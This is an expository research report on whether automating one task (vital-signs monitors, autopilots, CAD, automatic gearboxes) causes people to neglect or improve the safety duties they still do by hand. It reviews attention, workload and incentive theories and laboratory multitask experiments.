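# How automating one task affects the safety duties people still do by hand

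## The question and how it can be measured

Automation usually takes over part of a job and leaves the rest to the person who used to do all of it. An autopilot holds height and heading while the pilot still talks to air traffic control. Software marks suspicious spots on an X-ray while the radiologist still reads the whole image. Much research covers how well people supervise the automated part, and less covers the safety duties they still do themselves. Those duties might suffer because the person focuses on the machine, or benefit because the person has more time for them. The same question arises for people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input between steps) while holding other responsibilities.

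Nursing offers a simple case. On the wards of Manchester Royal Infirmary, a nurse takes each patient's vital signs every one to twelve hours, as Wilson, Parker and colleagues (2025) describe in *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*. A monitor measures blood pressure through an arm cuff and oxygen through a finger clip, and it derives the heart rate from the oxygen signal. But the nurse has to watch the patient and count breaths. Fast breathing is an early sign of serious illness, yet hospitals record breathing rate less often than any other vital sign. Cretikos, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) stress in *Respiratory rate* that a good oxygen reading is no substitute for it.

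When a nurse uses a new monitor to measure blood pressure, oxygen and heart rate, those measurements are the *automated task*, the part of a job that a machine now does, wholly or in part. Counting breaths is a *remaining duty*, a safety duty that the same person still holds and that the automation does not perform. If the nurse copies the numbers off the screen and moves on without counting, that would be *displacement*, a loss of attention, time or effort on a remaining duty because another task was automated. If the nurse uses the minute saved on taking a pulse to count breaths carefully, that would be *relief*, where automation frees capacity and the person does the remaining duty better. The monitor may also have no effect on how the nurse counts breaths.

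Automating one task may free attention for the duties people still do by hand. Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) compared drivers of manual and automatic cars in a city centre, where driving a manual requires frequent gear changes. Novices driving automatics detected more road signs than novices driving manuals, but among experienced drivers the type of gearbox made no difference. Shinar and colleagues' explanation is that changing gear demands attention until long practice makes it automatic, so removing that task could free attention only for novices.

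### Three failures that look alike

People who say that automation makes workers careless may mean any of three things. The table gives an example of each from two jobs. In one, workers use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image. In the other, doctors use software that warns them about unsafe prescriptions.

| Failure | Radiologist with CAD | Doctor with prescribing software |
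|---|---|---|
| Accepting a machine's error | Reports healthy tissue as suspicious because the software marked it | Cancels a safe drug because of a false alert |
| Missing an unmarked item | Overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark | Overlooks a dangerous combination that raised no alert |
| Neglecting a different duty | Overlooks a broken rib, which the software does not search for | Fails to check that the right patient's record is open |

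Two technical terms apply to the first two rows. *Automation complacency* is checking the automated task too little, so that the person misses the machine's failures. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the second term for both overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice. Neither term describes a nurse who trusts a reliable monitor and forgets to count breaths. Complacency can even involve the opposite shift of attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that it appears when manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one.

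The unmarked item is a borderline case, as a simulated prescribing experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* shows. When the software's alerts were correct, participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors than without the software. When the software failed to raise an alert it should have raised, they missed 28.7% more errors than without it. This could be read as a failure to check the software, whose job was to catch such errors, or as neglect of a duty the doctor never handed over, because a doctor remains responsible for a safe prescription whether or not an alert appears. Which reading fits depends on what the software is supposed to cover. If a CAD program searches for only one kind of abnormality and the radiologist must find all kinds, looking for the others is clearly a remaining duty.

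The rest of this report is about neglect of a duty other than the automated one. Unlike the other failures, this can happen even when the machine works flawlessly, so improving the machine may not fix it. For example, a better oxygen sensor would not get staff to count breaths.

Most research on automation measures how people deal with the machine's own output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that scored whether people accepted correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. They selected experiments that used this kind of score, so their count doesn't show how common it is in the field. But common definitions of overreliance have the same focus. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the term commonly means adopting a wrong output or delegating when one should not. A person could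 do perfectly on either measure without looking at anything outside the machine's task. Older research on industrial and aviation systems has a similar focus. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and analysed outcomes including routine performance, performance when the automation fails, and workload.

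### Bainbridge's ironies

Concern about the tasks automation leaves to people goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and few designers think about how to support that work. Most of the paper is about monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, which is the first row of the table. But Bainbridge also observed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts, and this claim applies to the remaining duties. She supported it with arguments and a handful of studies but did not test it directly. Thirty years later, *The ironies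 of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Attention and mental workload

Both displacement and relief depend on a plain fact about people: they can attend to only so much at once. *Mental workload* is how much of that limited capacity a job takes up. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected dozens of definitions and found none that everybody accepts. Several of them, though, amount to a ratio:

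mental workload = mental resources the work requires ÷ mental resources the person has available

When the ratio passes one, the person is overloaded and has to neglect something, perhaps the breath count. Automation makes the numerator smaller only if it removes more work than it adds, since supervising a machine is also work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well.

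When the ratio is very low, people have too little to do and also perform worse, a condition that *Examining the Mental Workload Associated With Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* calls underload. So a drop in workload does not by itself mean that the remaining duty is done better. Researchers estimate workload from questionnaires, task performance, and bodily signals. A nurse's report of an easier shift after the monitor arrives is useful, but researchers must separately measure whether anyone counted the breaths.

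### What researchers measure

The most direct measure is the *detection rate*, which is the number of events a person noticed divided by the number they should have noticed. Calculating it requires knowing which events really occurred, so experimenters often plant the events themselves. The detection rate should be reported with the number of false alarms, because a radiologist who calls every image suspicious will detect every tumour.

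In real work, the event a person must notice may occur once a month or once in a career. No experiment can wait that long, so experimenters plant events far more often than they would occur in real work. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and a higher rate of signals is among the common proposals for keeping a bored observer alert. Frequent planted events may therefore reduce the inattention an experiment is trying to measure, which would make its results understate neglect.

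*Response time* can reveal smaller changes than detection rate can. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian half a second later than usual has still detected the pedestrian, so the delay doesn't change the detection rate. But a missed event has no response time, so if automation makes people miss the hardest events, their average response time on the rest can stay flat or even improve.

Eye-tracking cameras record *gaze*, meaning where people look, how soon and for how long. In the driving simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers turned to the speed display sooner when they drove by hand than when the car drove itself, and they turned to a tablet sooner under automation. Their attention moved, but they were not necessarily neglecting a duty, because the car was controlling the speed. To show that automation displaces attention from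 the driver's remaining duties, a gaze study has to record looks at something the driver is still responsible for, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. Even then, people sometimes look straight at a thing and fail to notice it. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, that earlier studies disagreed on whether partial automation draws drivers' eyes off the road and whether it changes their workload.

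Hospitals, railways and airlines keep records of *completed checks*, which are easy to count but are also the easiest of the measures to misread. Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*, examined the breathing rates that nurses entered for 31 patients in Nottingham. Of the nurses' entries, 22.7% were exactly 20 breaths a minute and only 3.4% were 21. Human physiology doesn't explain so sharp a drop, and Gonem and colleagues suspect that nurses estimated many of the values. Some nurses may instead have counted for 15 seconds and multiplied by four, which can give 20 or 24 but never 21. Some may also have avoided entering 21 because it adds two points to the patient's early warning score, which may oblige the nurse to call for medical help. The form was complete every time, however the nurse arrived at the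 number. Bainbridge had already pointed out that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

It is also hard to check a nurse's count against a sensor, because the two can differ widely and neither is known to be right. Most of the readings from the wearable sensor in Nottingham fell between about 8 breaths a minute below the nurse's figure and 13 above it. In Manchester, Wilson and colleagues found that a different sensor came within three breaths a minute of the nurse's figure only 38.5% of the time.

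The duties exist to prevent *outcomes* such as crashes, deaths and late diagnoses, and a decline in how well people perform them would hardly matter if it never affected any outcome. But serious outcomes are rare and have many causes. A patient may die even when nurses do every breath count, and most skipped counts harm nobody. Detecting an effect therefore requires a very large number of patients or miles driven. Gonem and colleagues say that their small observational study cannot show whether automatic monitoring helps patients.

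### A fair comparison

None of these measures means much without something to compare it with. A finding that nurses with monitors skip a third of their breath counts would sound damning until one learned that nurses without monitors skip a third as well. The quantity of interest is a difference:

effect on the remaining duty = performance with automation − performance without it

A negative value is displacement and a positive value is relief. Shinar and colleagues made this comparison in their driving study by measuring how well drivers detected signs with manual and automatic gearboxes. Many studies of automation instead compare a reliable machine with an unreliable one, or look only at people who already have the machine.

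Both sides of the comparison should also have the same staffing and total workload, because employers often buy machines to save labour. If a hospital installs monitors and gives each nurse two more patients, and breath counts then fall, the extra patients may fully explain the drop. Other changes can increase the counts. Cretikos and colleagues cite a hospital study in which the share of ward patients whose breathing rate was recorded at least once a day rose from 30% to 90% within a year of the introduction of a new scoring system and new charts. If the same wards had also bought monitors that year, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the monitors appear to have a large relief effect.

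Asking staff can suggest what else to control for, but it does not solve the problem. Ansell, Meyer and Thompson (2014) interviewed ten ward nurses in New Zealand about times they had left out the breath count. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the nurses did not always connect the omissions with machines that took the other vital signs. They also mentioned time pressure, interruptions and their own judgement that a particular patient did not need the count.

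Because automation is supposed to reduce work, keeping "the same total amount of work" should mean holding the assignment fixed, such as the number of patients, the number of images to read, or the route and traffic. The researcher must allow the load the person feels to fall, since that is how automation would bring relief. A manager who expects to fill the freed time with new tasks needs a further comparison to measure the combined effect of automation and those tasks.

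It also helps to repeat the comparison at more than one level of difficulty. Bainbridge describes research in which people controlled a simple system better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another study she cites, pilots reported planning ahead less deeply under autopilot when outside conditions were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Planning was the pilots' job in both situations. A researcher who had tested only one of them would have found either displacement, under abnormal outside conditions, or relief, in the aircraft emergency, but not both.

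## Theories that predict neglect and theories that predict relief

Bainbridge's pilots planned more deeply under autopilot in one kind of trouble and less deeply in another, so any theory that predicts automation always harms the remaining duties, or always helps them, is wrong. A useful theory must specify when each effect occurs. Psychologists have mostly studied how much attention a person has and where it goes, while economists have studied what a worker gains by spending time on one duty instead of another. Models from either field can predict relief or neglect, depending on the assumptions made about the job.

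### One pool of attention or several

The simplest theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973, is that all tasks draw mental effort from one general pool. When two tasks together need more than the pool holds, at least one of them suffers. Automating one task frees effort for others, so a nurse who no longer takes a pulse by hand has more left for counting breaths. The theory therefore predicts relief, provided the nurse was short of effort to begin with.

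Experimenters soon found pairs of tasks that did not fit a single pool, because making one task harder did nothing to the other. The psychologist Christopher Wickens reviewed more than 50 such studies and concluded that people have several pools. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, separates them along four lines:

- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and carrying out an action
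- spatial material, as against words
- seeing, as against hearing
- focal vision, which people use to read and to recognise objects, as against ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and helps them walk straight or stay in a lane

Two tasks interfere more when they are hard and when they draw on the same mental resources. Wickens scores this interference from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0, 1 or 2 points for difficulty, and the pair gets one more point for each of the four divisions between resources where both tasks fall on the same side.

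For example, a delivery driver must watch for pedestrians, which is hard (2 points). Reading messages from the depot is also hard (2). Both tasks are perceptual, visual and focal, but one is spatial and the other verbal, so they share three pools, which adds 3 points and brings the total to 7. Steering is easy for a practised driver (1) and overlaps with watching for pedestrians only in being visual and spatial, so that pair scores 5. On this scoring, software that handled the messages would protect pedestrians more than software that kept the van in its lane. Kahneman's single-pool theory gives no reason to expect a difference, except that reading messages is harder than steering.

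Wickens reports a driving simulator experiment that supports this way of counting. Drivers met unexpected hazards on three kinds of road while doing an extra task presented by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower screen. A version of the score accounted for 98% of the variation in their responses to the hazards, though it was fitted to only nine conditions. It predicted lane keeping poorly. Drivers could stay in their lane using ambient vision while looking down, and they protected lane keeping at the expense of the other tasks.

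The interference score measures how much two tasks interfere, but it cannot be used to predict which one will suffer, because that depends on the person's priorities. Wickens also stresses that the theory is of little use when a person has capacity to spare. Freed capacity should therefore help overloaded people and make no difference to the rest. This fits Shinar and colleagues' finding that only novice drivers gained from an automatic gearbox.

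### Capacity that shrinks

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton argue for a *malleable attentional resources theory*, in which a person's attentional capacity shrinks to match a fall in mental workload. The two accounts above are usually applied as if that capacity stayed the same when a machine took over some of the work.

In a made-up example, a worker has 100 units of capacity, of which one task takes 50 and a safety duty takes 30. A machine takes over the task, and supervising it takes only 10. If the worker's capacity stays fixed, 60 units are now spare. If it shrinks to 50, only 10 are spare, which is still enough on an ordinary day. But if an emergency raises the safety duty to 70 units, the total becomes 80, which a worker with fixed capacity can handle and one with shrunken capacity can't. Before automation, the same emergency would have needed 120 units, more than either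 worker had. So the theory that capacity shrinks predicts decay mainly in jobs that were manageable before automation, and mainly when demand jumps.

Young and Stanton tested the idea in a driving simulator in 2002. Participants drove with no automation, with automatic speed control, with automatic steering, or with both. When they had attention to spare from driving, they did a *secondary task*, judging whether pairs of rotated figures matched. Young and Stanton's measure of capacity was the number of correct answers divided by the time each driver spent looking at the figures. This ratio fell as the car did more of the driving.

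Drivers may also have given fewer answers per second of looking because a car that steers itself let them take their time over the figures, not because they had lost capacity. Participants gave more correct answers in total when the car did more of the driving, which would have counted as relief if the figures had been pedestrians. The experiment is better evidence that people slow down when they have no need to hurry than that they become unable to go faster.

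Young, who became a rail accident inspector, later applied the theory to trains. In *Automation and mental workload*, a paper for the European Union's railway agency (ERA), he discusses a London Underground train that left Notting Hill Gate station in 2018 with a passenger trapped in its doors and dragged her about 15 metres into the tunnel. The train drove itself between stations, while the operator worked the doors, watched the platform and started the train. Young attributes the operator's failure to notice her partly to low workload and repetition. But an operator who has closed the doors thousands of times without trapping anyone has also learned not to expect a trapped passenger, and that alone could explain the failure, without any loss of attentional capacity.

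### Where people expect to see something

Wickens built a separate model around expectation. It is called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value, and it predicts where a person will look next. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula as they built it into NASA software that simulates pilots:

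P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

AOI stands for "area of interest", such as a window or a dial. The capital letters describe that place:

- S, salience, is how strongly an event there catches the eye.
- EF, effort, is how far the eyes or head must move to get there.
- EX, expectancy, is how often something changes there.
- V, value, is how much it matters to see it.

The lowercase letters are weights, and P works as a score rather than a probability. The higher a place scores relative to other places, the more likely the next glance is to go there. In the NASA software effort, expectancy and value range from 0 to 1, while a flashing alert has a salience of 4 until the simulated pilot notices it. With equal weights, something that doesn't flash, such as a patient breathing too fast, cannot outscore a flashing alert.

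Automation can also change the value term, and it can do so in either direction. In an example that Gore and colleagues work through, a pilot has two tasks: avoiding collisions, with a weight of 0.8, and holding speed and heading, with a weight of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

If an autopilot holds speed and heading so dependably that the pilot stops thinking about them, avoiding collisions gets the whole weight. The value of the window then rises to 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60, so the model predicts relief.

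If the pilot instead has a display of nearby aircraft and treats watching it as half the job of avoiding collisions, the window's relevance to that task drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and its value falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. The relevance of the navigation display, which now shows the traffic, rises from 0 to 0.5 for avoiding collisions, and its value rises from 0.08 to 0.48. If some aircraft carry no transponder and never appear on the display, the pilot must still look out for them, but the model predicts that the pilot will look out less.

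Expectancy works in a similar way. If a monitor's alarm catches most of the patients who are getting worse, a nurse who also counts breaths by hand will seldom find anything new. The nurse learns this from experience and counts less often, even though the few patients the alarm misses are the ones who need the count most.

Pilots in simulators miss events they have no reason to expect. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 simulator studies containing events such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when an earlier surprise had alerted them. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% in both cases. The 50% is probably somewhat too high, because many of the studies behind it used a compelling cockpit display that drew the pilots' eyes down.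 The predictions of an extended version of SEEV had a correlation of 0.73 with the miss rates, so they accounted for about half of the variation.

The model does better at predicting ordinary scanning. Wickens, Sebok and Bzost report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. Such fits call for some caution, because analysts usually set expectancy and value by judgement and could choose numbers that suit the data. This objection is weaker for *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, in which Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003) took an expected-value model from an earlier experiment and found that it accounted for 94% of the variation in the scanning of 12 pilots.

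### What the manager can count

The discussion so far leaves out what workers gain from doing one task instead of another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that rewarding one duty can reduce the effort workers put into another. Factory workers paid by the piece, for example, may neglect their machines because the factory measures their output but not how well they maintain the equipment.

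For example, suppose the model describes a nurse who divides time between counting breaths, which nobody can verify, and electronic charting, which the system times and totals. For a fixed wage, the nurse is content to work ten minutes per patient and doesn't mind how those minutes are split. Working T minutes, where T is more than ten, is as unpleasant to the nurse as losing (T − 10)²/2 pence, so each extra minute is worse than the last. The benefit to the patient is the minutes of breath-counting multiplied by the minutes of charting, because an unrecorded count is useless and so is a chart with an invented count.

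On a fixed wage, the hospital asks for five minutes of each and gets them. The benefit is 5 × 5 = 25.

The hospital then pays a bonus of 2 pence per minute of charting. Counting breaths earns nothing and now costs the nurse 2 pence a minute in lost bonus, so the nurse stops counting breaths. The nurse charts for twelve minutes, stopping when one more minute would cause more than 2 pence of displeasure. The nurse works longer than before, but the benefit is 0 × 12 = 0. A bonus of a tenth of a penny would also have ended the breath-counting. For this reason, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when an employer can measure part of the work perfectly.

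Real nurses are not so easily bought, and the result depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that a minute on one task is a minute lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the general case. If the measured task can be measured without error, and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10. If the fraction is 1, the best bonus is zero. If it is a half, the best bonus is 5. If it is minus a half, because doing one task makes the other easier, the best bonus is 15. For example, a nurse who has to stand at the bedside to earn the bonus can also watch the patient's chest from there,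 so rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one.

The result also fails if the nurse cares about the breath count for its own sake. If a minute of counting gives the nurse professional satisfaction worth 3 pence, a 2-pence bonus for other work won't draw the nurse away. The employer can also give the two duties to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first.

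The model predicts a risk from automation that the theories of attention do not. New equipment often keeps a log, so a ward manager who previously couldn't see how promptly nurses took blood pressures can now see it to the minute. If nurses give priority to what managers monitor, they may then neglect the breath count even though the machine takes up none of their attention. But if the machine takes over the measured task completely and its target disappears, nurses no longer have that reason to neglect the breath count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence concerns sales staff and fast-food managers, so it supports the general mechanism but not any particular claim about safety.

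### When the job feels safer

People may also take less care because they feel protected. This is *risk compensation*, a form of *behavioural adaptation*, which is a change in how people act after a safety or assistance system is introduced that its designers did not intend. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. Risk compensation predicts that a nurse who assumes a monitored patient is safe will skip the breath count even on a quiet shift.

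The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and argued that people keep their risk at a constant target, so safety equipment has no long-run effect on risk unless it changes that target. The evidence is against this. Road deaths per head in the United States fell by more than half between 1970 and 2019, even though Americans drove much more. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced road deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. Compensation seems to depend on whether people notice the protection and can gain something by taking more risk. For example, a taxi driver can use better brakes to arrive sooner, but a seat belt offers no similar benefit.

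### The economists' case for relief

AI has recently revived the argument that automation improves the remaining duties. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from an idea of the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some jobs the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product. Safety work is often like that. For example, a perfect blood pressure reading is not much help if nobody notices that the patient can hardly breathe.

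In the version that the aleximas post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out, a worker spreads h hours evenly over n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. When a machine takes over k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the n − k that are left. Each of those now gets h/(n − k) hours instead of h/n. Write q for the worker's old quality on each task and θ for the machine's quality. Output changes by a factor of

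(θ/q)^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

A worker with five tasks who hands over one has 25% more time for each of the other four. Four improvements of 25% multiply to 1.25⁴, or about 2.44, so the job as a whole goes better as long as the machine does its task at least 41% as well as the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it is a clear argument for relief.

The model in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) rests on two assumptions that matter for safety duties. The first is that more time always means better work. The paper itself says that the remaining tasks improve *if* their quality depends on attention. A radiologist with twice as long for a difficult scan may well find more, but a nurse who has counted breaths for a full minute learns little from counting for a second one. The second assumption is that workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks. The model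 leaves out bonuses that could draw their effort elsewhere and distractions such as phones.

*Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023) provides a field test of the mechanism at four supermarkets in Singapore, where some checkouts had a machine that took the customer's payment. Cashiers rotated between these and ordinary checkouts, so the study could compare each cashier's performance at both. Cashiers scanned items more than 10% faster when a machine took the payment, and the slower cashiers gained the most. At the ordinary checkouts, a cashier who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to handle the payment, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same effort.

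Gong and Png borrow Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the more effort a worker puts into one task, the harder it is to put effort into another. Under this assumption, workers neglect a task when their employer raises the reward for a competing one, and a machine that takes over the competing task brings relief by letting them give more effort to the task that remains. These predictions are compatible, and a single new machine could have both effects at once.

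The cashier result is encouraging, but scanning is a poor stand-in for a safety duty. Scanning was most of what remained of the cashiers' job, and customers were watching them do it. If a cashier had stopped, the queue would have stopped too, whereas skipping a breath count usually has no visible effect. Gong and Png also measured speed, not errors.

### Where five freed minutes go

Suppose a nurse spends ten minutes with each patient: five measuring blood pressure, pulse and oxygen, and five on an examination that no machine performs, which includes counting breaths, looking at the wound and noticing confusion. A monitor then takes over the readings, freeing five minutes. As in the O-ring model, each minute the nurse spends on a task adds one point to its quality, and the value of the visit is the quality of the readings multiplied by the quality of the examination. The monitor's readings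 are as good as the nurse's were, at 5 points, and improve to 6 if the nurse watches for loose sensors and false alarms.

| What the nurse does after automation | Minutes of examination | Quality of readings | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before automation) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Gives all five minutes to the examination | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Gives all five minutes to new work | 5 | 5 | 25, plus the new work |
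| Watches the monitor for five minutes | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Watches the monitor for seven minutes | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The examination gains time only if watching the monitor and doing new work together take less than five minutes. In the last row they take more, so the visit is worse than it was without the monitor, even though the readings are better.

The doubling in the second row is too optimistic. If the nurse has found everything there is to find after six minutes, the value is 30, not 50, and it makes no difference whether the nurse spends the five minutes on the patient or on the monitor. Relief is largest for duties that were badly short of time before automation.

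In many organisations, new work is the most likely use of the time, because they often automate to get more done. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating project review, notes that an organisation can use the hours it saves to take on more projects or can assign those hours elsewhere. If the new work is a second patient, each patient still gets a five-minute examination, and the hospital examines twice as many people in the same time. A study that measured only minutes per patient would show no effect. If the new work is something that managers count, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that it will take more than the five minutes saved and cut into the examination.

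Workers also have some choice in how they use the time that automation frees. *But I Like Doing This!* (Gans, 2026) models people who put unpaid extra time into tasks they enjoy. An employer can require a minimum on each task but cannot easily stop someone from doing more of a pleasant one. Whether a nurse spends the freed time counting breaths then depends on whether the nurse likes doing it, and drivers may prefer using a phone to watching the road.

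The nurse may also spend the freed minutes on nothing in particular. A fixed-capacity theory predicts that five idle minutes do no harm, while Young and Stanton's theory predicts that capacity starts to decay during them and the examination that remains gets worse. The examination would still last five minutes, so timing it would not reveal the decline, but planting something for the nurse to find would.

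### What would count against each theory

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same job, so a finding of neglect or relief is seldom enough to identify which one caused it. The table therefore pairs each theory's prediction with a result that would count against that theory when its condition is met.

| Theory | Prediction for the remaining duty | Observation that would count against it |
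|---|---|---|
| Single pool of effort | Relief, if the person was overloaded before | An overloaded person loses a demanding task, takes on nothing else, and does the duty no better |
| Multiple resources | Most relief when the automated task used the same resources as the duty | For an overloaded person with a visual duty, automating a listening task helps as much as automating an equally hard visual one |
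| Malleable attentional resources | Decay when workload becomes very low, worst when demand suddenly rises | After a long quiet spell with automation, people handle a sudden, difficult event as well as people who stayed busy |
| SEEV | Neglect if automation lowers the expectancy or value of looking where the duty requires; relief if it lowers them for competing places | People look just as often at a place after events there have become rarer and less important to them, with salience and effort unchanged |
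| Multitask incentives | Neglect if automation leads to stronger rewards for a competing, measured task; relief if it removes that task | Employers raise the reward for the competing task, and workers who don't otherwise favour the duty give it as much effort as before |
| Risk compensation | Less care, if people feel safer and gain something by relaxing | People notice the protection and could save time by relaxing, but take as much care as before |
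| O-ring automation | Relief, if freed time goes to the duty and more time improves it | Workers have freed time and want the whole job to go well, but spend none of it on a duty that more time would improve |

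## Laboratory experiments with several tasks at once

To test these theories, a researcher needs a job made up of known tasks, a machine that can take over one of them, and a score for each of the others. Real jobs rarely offer all three, so psychologists often use an artificial one. A common choice is the *Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, a computer program from NASA's Langley Research Center that imitates parts of a pilot's work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, used a version with three tasks, which ran at the same time in separate windows of one screen:

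- **Tracking.** A target drifts about, and the participant uses a joystick to hold it in the centre of the window.
- **Fuel management.** The participant keeps two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks. Flow rates vary, and now and then a pump stops working for a minute.
- **Engine monitoring.** Four dials show temperature and pressure. Their pointers never stop moving, and the participant must notice when one goes out of range.

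Monitoring gets a detection rate and a response time. For tracking and fuel management, the program records the distance from the target over and over and computes

RMS error = √(average of the squared distances)

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. A participant who is always 1 centimetre off target scores 1, while one who is exactly on target half the time and 2 centimetres off the other half scores √2, or about 1.4, although the average distance is the same. The score is therefore sensitive to people neglecting a task for a while, as they would if displacement occurred here.

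Software can take over any of the three tasks, and the other two are then remaining duties.

### The complacency experiments

The best-known result from this set-up concerns the automated task. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, in four sessions of 30 minutes. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while software monitored the dials, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The share of faults the software caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose software caught a constant share were catching far fewer of its misses than people whose software switched.

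The 1992 report gives an early account of this design, with 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. At high reliability the software caught 14 of them (87.5%) and left two for the person, and at low reliability it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability stayed well below that. Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. When the software stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

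Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the reliability conditions in either of the two manual tasks, tracking and fuel management, though summaries often omit this result. People who neglected the software did not do measurably better at the manual tasks than people who watched it closely.

This result does not show whether automation helped or harmed the manual tasks, because there was no comparison group that worked by hand throughout. Participants did all three tasks by hand only during ten minutes of practice and in the last 20 minutes, after the software had stopped.

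### Attention moved towards the manual work

The 1993 paper also reports that when monitoring the dials was their only task, participants caught the software's misses very efficiently, regardless of the software's reliability pattern. They could supervise the software, but they did it badly when they had other tasks.

This fits *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review reports that both experts and beginners show it and that simple practice does not remove it.

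In these experiments, people did their manual work but neglected to supervise the machine. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the machine simply drew their attention away from everything else. A nurse who behaved like the participants would count the breaths but fail to notice that the monitor's cuff had slipped.

Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with this. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes earlier research in which people looked at the automated monitoring task less often when the tracking task became harder. They also reported trusting the automation less, so greater trust is unlikely to explain why they looked at it less.

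However, part of the shift may have come from following instructions. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because software would do the monitoring, although participants still had to catch the software's misses. A nurse who receives a new monitor may get no such advice about where to put the freed attention. Tracking also gives quick feedback that breath-counting lacks, because the target visibly drifts away within seconds when someone neglects the joystick. In Wickens's model of where people look, the tracking window has high expectancy because something is always changing there.

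### Comparisons with fully manual work

The other experiment in the 1992 report makes the comparison that the complacency design lacks. Twenty-four young adults did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. Three groups of six then let the software do one task for ten minutes, a different task for each group, before going back to manual work. They repeated this cycle four times. A fourth group never had automation.

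People mostly did better at the tasks they still did by hand. They tracked more accurately when software took over the dials or the fuel, and they responded to the dials faster when software took over the tracking or the fuel. They also detected more faults on the dials, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Fuel management improved too, but scores varied so much that chance could explain the improvement. Performance after the automated period did not differ significantly from performance before it, so practice within a cycle probably does not explain the gains.

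Automating the tracking helped people detect faults on the dials at first, but the benefit disappeared in later rounds as they got used to the tasks. It also disappeared for response times, which still had room to improve, so near-perfect detection scores may not fully explain the change. Like Shinar and colleagues' experienced drivers, practised participants were probably less overloaded, so automation helped them less.

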